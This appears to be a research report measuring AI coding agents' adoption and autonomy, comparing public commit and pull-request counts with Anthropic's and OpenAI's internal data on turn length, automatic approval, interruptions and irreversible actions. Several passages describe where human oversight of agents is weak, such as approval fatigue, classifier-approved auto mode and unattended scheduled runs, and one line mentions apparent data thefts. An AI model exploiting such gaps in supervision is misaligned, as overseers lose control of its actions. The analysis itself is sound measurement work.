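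An observer who knew a detector's error rates could correct the total without knowing which flagged commits were wrong, but these rates vary from agent to agent. The better detector in the table found half of all agents' commits, but only 2.4% of Claude Code's when Horikawa and colleagues left Claude Code out of the detector's training data. A detector could likewise miss almost all of a new agent's commits.

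Even a perfect detector of AI-written code wouldn't measure agent use. One developer might accept a 20-line function from an autocomplete tool, another might paste it from ChatGPT, and a third might have an agent write it, run the tests and commit it. The three functions could be identical, since the same model can power all three tools. The finished code doesn't record the tool calls that distinguish the agent's work from the other two.

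A detector can't learn this difference from the training data either. Horikawa and colleagues label a commit human if it has no recognised AI mark, so the human group includes autocompleted code, pasted code and probably some unmarked agent work. They note that 5.0% of 6,618 pull requests labelled human in AIDev contained explicit agent identifiers. The detector may therefore have been right in some of the cases counted as mistakes, which would make it better than its results in the table, but nobody can tell by how much.

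### Agents' share of public commits

The best estimate of AI coding tools' share of all public GitHub commits is roughly 5%, for the week of 16 March 2026. It comes from AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026), which divides the commits attributed to these tools by all public commits. Claude Code alone accounted for 2.6 million of that week's 57.8 million commits, or 4.5%, up from 0.7% less than six months earlier. The tools' true share was almost certainly higher, because some of the work done with them is unmarked.

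A widely repeated figure of 4% of commits for Claude Code alone comes from O'Laughlin, Ontiveros and Nanos (2026), in *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*. In February, they predicted that Claude Code would pass 20% of daily commits by the end of the year.

*a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers far fewer projects but documents its method much better. It examines 5,682 repositories behind widely used software packages and looks for four kinds of mark: an agent as author, an AI co-author, a line crediting AI assistance, and formats specific to one tool. The share of commits with a mark rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Most of the rise came by March 2026, and the share then stayed close to 5%.

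Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk found under 1% in fifteen large projects for the first half of 2026, counting only the first two kinds of mark. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* repeats the count on both sets of projects.

| Repositories, first half of 2026 | Two kinds of mark | Four kinds of mark |
|---|---|---|
| RedMonk's 15 large projects | 0.54% | 1.05% |
| 5,682 critical repositories | 3.57% | 4.13% |

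Counting two more kinds of mark raised the share by about half a percentage point, while changing which projects were sampled raised it by three. Even in the larger sample, ten repositories contained 41% of the marked commits found over the year, and about four in five active repositories had none.

The 5% figure for all of GitHub may also be out of date. GitHub's chief operating officer, quoted by Claw Times, said the platform was receiving 275 million commits a week in spring 2026. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* gives a later rate of 7.4 billion commits a month, about six times the spring rate. If agents caused much of that growth, their share has probably risen well above 5%.

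### GitHub's own figures

Agents have a much larger share in GitHub's count of pull requests. GitHub published its annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), in October. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), over 40% of the pull requests opened in September began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March.

The fairest comparison is between the March figures of 17% of pull requests and 5% of public commits, because both describe the same month. Part of the gap arises because one figure counts pull requests and the other counts commits. Khosravani and Mockus found that Codex produced more pull requests than any other agent but was almost absent from commits, so a commit count misses most of its work. GitHub can also see private repositories and use internal records to identify agents. Public commits were only about a fifth of all commits in spring,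 based on totals from AI Focus and Claw Times.

Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, which also counts pull requests, found agents' marks on 32.5% of a sample of public ones up to 27 September. If agents really started 40% of public pull requests, their marks were on about four in five of those, which would be surprisingly good recall.

GitHub's overall 40% can't show how many public pull requests are missing a mark. *Agent Trends* lists about 2.1 million marked public pull requests in the week to 25 October, which is only about 8% of the roughly 26 million a week that GitHub counted in September (110 million for the month). Most of the rest are probably in private repositories, where agents' share could be higher or lower than in public ones.

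### Correcting a count for missing marks

Suppose agents open 1,000 pull requests a month on a platform, and people open another 1,500. In May, 40% of the agents' pull requests carry a mark, so an outsider counts 400 and reports an agent share of 16%. In June, a popular agent stops signing its work by default, and only 20% carry a mark. The outsider now counts 200 and reports 8%, half the May share, although developers delegated just as much work.

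Dividing each month's count by that month's recall gives the true number, 1,000, for both May (400 ÷ 0.4) and June (200 ÷ 0.2). But an outsider who reused May's recall in June would get 500 (200 ÷ 0.4), half the true number.

An outsider can estimate the missing recall by checking a sample by hand. Each month, they pick 300 unmarked pull requests at random and find out how developers made them. The share written by agents is an estimate of the share among all unmarked pull requests.

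| Step | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| Marked pull requests | 400 | 200 |
| Unmarked pull requests | 2,100 | 2,300 |
| Unmarked ones checked | 300 | 300 |
| Agents' work among those checked | 86 | 104 |
| Estimated agents' work among all unmarked | 602 | 797 |
| Estimated total | 1,002 | 997 |

The estimates now show little change in agent use. With samples of this size, each total could be off by a little over 100 in either direction by chance, so the check could detect a halving of agent use but not a 5% change.

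The checker needs evidence other than the marks, and reading the code won't provide it, given how badly the detectors performed. The checker could ask the developers, but they have to answer honestly, and the result also depends on who replies. If everyone who worked without an agent replies in May, but only half of those who used one do, 43 of the 257 replies are for agent pull requests, and the estimated total falls from 1,002 to 751.

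The questions also need to define "agent" clearly, or some developers will include autocomplete. The sample has to cover small repositories as well as famous ones. The outsider should also check some marked pull requests, in case a person copied an agent's branch name.

The published hand checks mostly look for work wrongly attributed to agents. Robbes and colleagues examined about 400 commits, 400 files and 400 pull requests that their rules had flagged, and found that 2% of the commits and one of the pull requests were clear mistakes. Khosravani and Mockus hand-checked 495 items but say that absolute recall remains unknown. Both teams can therefore be fairly confident about the agent work they found, but not about how much they missed.

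Records of agent sessions would be better evidence than developers' answers because they show which tools the model called and what it changed. Those records belong to the developers who ran the sessions, their employers and the companies that supply the agents.

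## Anthropic's own measurements as a check on outside signals

Anthropic has records of Claude Code sessions, including approvals and interruptions that don't appear in public repositories. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic's study of millions of interactions between people and agents, reports results from these records. If tokens, page requests and pull requests are good proxies for how people use agents, they should reflect at least some of what Anthropic found.

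### Whole sessions and single tool calls

The study counted an AI system as an agent if it had tools that let it act, for example by running code or messaging another agent. Its data came from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies build Claude into their own products. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, and parts of the analysis used 500,000 sessions. The API data was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls.

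Anthropic can't reliably tell which API requests belong to the same task, so it examined each tool call separately, together with the conversation that led to it. Agents that make many tool calls are therefore overrepresented, as they are in token shares.

For Claude Code, the main measure of autonomy was turn length, the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. For the API, Claude read each tool call and judged its field, its risk and whether a person was involved. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from checking these judgements against the underlying data.

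| What Anthropic measured | Result | Token records | Web traffic | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns | From under 25 to over 45 minutes | Roughly, if the platform links requests | No | Not for Claude Code |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% for newer users, over 40% for experienced ones | No | No | No |
| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% for new users, 9% for experienced ones | No | No | No |
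| Tool calls for software engineering | Nearly 50% | Yes, if the platform labels topics | No | No, they cover little else |
| Tool calls with a person involved | 73% | No | No | Only later review |
| Tool calls that can't be undone | 0.8% | No | A few, such as purchases | No |

### How long Claude worked before stopping

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the period, but the longest turns got longer. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

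The rise was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models weren't the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the tool and given it more ambitious tasks. This is plausible, but even a sharp improvement would look gradual in the chart, because it shows a seven-day average and users don't all switch to a new model at once.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which used Claude Code records from employers, did find a jump in a later period. The same one-in-1,000 measure had stayed between 70 and 100 minutes with the previous model. It spiked above 150 soon after developers began using Opus 4.7, then settled near 90.

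The measure also depends on who uses the product. Suppose Claude Code handles a million turns a week, and 1,000 of them last over 45 minutes. If new users add another million turns, all short, only one turn in 2,000 lasts that long. The length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds then falls, even though the original users work exactly as before. Anthropic suggests that something like this contributed to a decline after mid-January, when the number of Claude Code users doubled within weeks.

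An API platform could estimate the length of a run from the times of its requests, if it could tell which requests belonged to the same run. Token totals are a poor substitute because an agent uses hardly any tokens while it waits. Jellyfish Research found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish.

Outsiders can learn even less about long runs from pull requests. Copilot opens a draft pull request early, so they can tell roughly when the work started, but Claude Code's users usually open one after the work is done. In Jellyfish Research's data, the longest 0.1% of turns led to an average of 0.178 merged pull requests each, so at least 82% of them led to none. The shortest 90% of turns averaged 0.016 each, but there are 900 times as many of them, so they led to roughly 80 times as many merged pull requests in total.

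### Two users who look the same from outside

Approval happens on the user's side, after the model requests a tool and before the tool runs. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Claude Code could only read files by default and needed the user's explicit approval to edit them or run commands. Users could switch to automatic approval.

In an invented example, two developers each give an agent the 31-round repair from earlier. Each agent looks up one page of documentation and produces one pull request. The first developer reads and approves every tool call, while the second turns on automatic approval and leaves for lunch.

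| Record | Approves every step | Approves no steps |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 1,085,000 | 1,085,000 |
| Requests that end in a tool call | 30 | 30 |
| Web pages fetched | 1 | 1 |
| Pull requests | 1 | 1 |
| Tool calls approved by hand | 30 | 0 |

Only the last row differs, and no outside count includes it. If 1,000 developers switched from the first habit to the second, they would stop approving each step, but their tokens, page requests and pull requests would stay the same. The first developer's requests would have longer pauses between them, but slow tests also cause pauses.

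Public instruction files don't solve the problem, because they record what developers wanted, which may be very different from how the agent ran. In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, Yan (2026) examined 481 CLAUDE.md files, which contain rules such as asking before deleting production data. Only about 4 to 16% of the security rules that Yan's search picked up matched a control built into Claude Code. Even for those, the file doesn't show whether the developer had switched the control on.

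### What approvals and interruptions measure

About 20% of sessions used full automatic approval among people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A typical session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). New users therefore interrupted about once in five sessions, and experienced users about once in three.

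Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise agents, but they step in when something goes wrong instead of approving each action. It also acknowledges another explanation, that experienced users set harder tasks, which need more correction. The interruption rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations, which have different implications for safety.

Approving every step does not guarantee close supervision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and warns that people stop paying close attention after many of them. The first developer in the example might have clicked "approve" 30 times without reading anything, and someone with automatic approval might have watched the whole run.

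Reading agents' output closely also becomes impractical as agents do more. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents' interactive working hours at the company outnumbered employees' by 6 to 1 in August. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

A change in Anthropic's product has since made the approval rate harder to compare over time. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, unless the customer had chosen another default (Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). In this mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions in place of the user, so automatic approval would have risen that week even if users trusted Claude no more than before. Inside data can therefore shift when a company changes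 a default, just as counts of agents' marks in public code do.

Outsiders can measure interruptions if users publish their session logs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to publish theirs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted about 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. One turn in 1,000 lasted 55 minutes or more, also fairly close to Anthropic's result.

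Anthropic found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse, with clarification questions in only about 3% of turns. The results may differ because the developers who published their logs were early adopters, who may work differently from most users, or because the studies counted different things as clarification.

The logs also show supervision that approvals and interruptions don't capture. After about 46% of turns, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in their next message.

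### Fields of use, human involvement and risk

Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls on Anthropic's API, and no other field had more than a few per cent. An outsider's estimate of software's share would depend almost entirely on which signal they used. Programming made up over half of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025, which is close to Anthropic's figure, although OpenRouter's tokens included chat. An estimate from web traffic would be very different, since HUMAN Security found 94% of agents' traffic on retail, media and travel sites. Someone looking only at pull requests would conclude that agents do almost nothing but software. Topic labels on tokens are clearly the best of the three signals here, though the close match may be partly luck.

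Claude classified 73% of API tool calls as having some human involvement. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic treats these estimates as upper bounds because Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic can't see from its API data whether a customer's staff check the result after the last tool call, but pull requests can show some of this later review.

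Only 0.8% of the tool calls, about 8,000 in the sample, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude also scored groups of similar tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. The more autonomous actions were not always riskier. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk.

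Token counts can't distinguish these two cases, and neither leaves a pull request. Web data does a little better, because a purchase or a login page indicates that more is at stake than in reading an article. Even Anthropic couldn't always tell whether an action was real, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were security tests.

### Do inside and outside trends move together?

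The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. OpenRouter's weekly tokens also doubled between early January and 9 February, so the inside and outside figures both show very fast growth in use. But Claude Code's longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January, so OpenRouter's surge would have been a misleading guide to how long Claude Code worked alone in those weeks.

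OpenAI's data on its agent, Codex, gives a second comparison. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that Codex's weekly users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June, or at least 38% a month. Agents' tokens on OpenRouter grew about 14-fold between February and August, or roughly 55% a month. Tokens should grow faster than users if each user also delegates more, and the Codex data suggests that users did. The share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May.

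The same study shows how much a product's share of tokens can differ from its share of users. Fewer than 1% of individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, but it produced 16.5% of the output tokens that individuals generated across Codex and ChatGPT. The average Codex user must therefore have generated about 20 times as many output tokens as the average person who used only ChatGPT. Among business customers, 17.3% of users had used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of the output tokens.

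OpenAI's figures also support the earlier warning about tool calls. In the week before 11 June, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used a tool. If ChatGPT had ten turns for every Codex turn, it would have accounted for 78% of the two products' turns with tool calls, even though Johnston and colleagues treat it as the conversational product.

One outside estimate is reasonably close to Anthropic's own figure. Clark's data on OpenRouter implied about five tool-calling requests to Anthropic's models for each finished answer, while Anthropic found an average of about 10 actions per prompt in Claude Code. A lower figure is expected for OpenRouter, partly because its data include quick lookups.

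The Codex study's main results don't cover approvals or interruptions. Unlike Anthropic's measure of running time, the study's measure adds up the time of all the turns a user's agents run in a day, including simultaneous ones. An OpenAI employee at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours of agent work per day. An agent count based on time would depend on whether the observer measured the longest single run or the total.

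### Limits of the check

Anthropic's study covers one company's products. Its strongest results come from Claude Code, which people overwhelmingly use for software, so those results may not apply to agents that shop or answer customers' questions. The study ended in early 2026, before most of the growth in OpenRouter's agent tokens and in agents' share of GitHub pull requests.

The Claude Code results also cover only interactive sessions, and Anthropic says that non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. Non-interactive use is likely to have the least supervision. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes scheduled runs in which a classifier can approve the agent's actions instead of a person. We can therefore learn little about unattended agents from the reported rates of approval and interruption.

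Anthropic also has an interest in how its results are interpreted. It sells Claude Code, and it uses the results to argue against rules that would require people to approve every action. The evidence on approval fatigue supports that argument, but it comes from Anthropic too.

Anthropic's records don't show how many software projects use any company's agents, so its June study cites the public GitHub searches by Robbes and colleagues instead.

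Outsiders are beginning to get some access to Anthropic's internal data. In a pilot described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three research groups designed their own studies, but Anthropic collected the data and gave them only aggregate results. The company has also started publishing measures of how well it oversees agents on its own systems. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it plans to bring in outside evaluators with access to internal data, who could monitor those measures independently.
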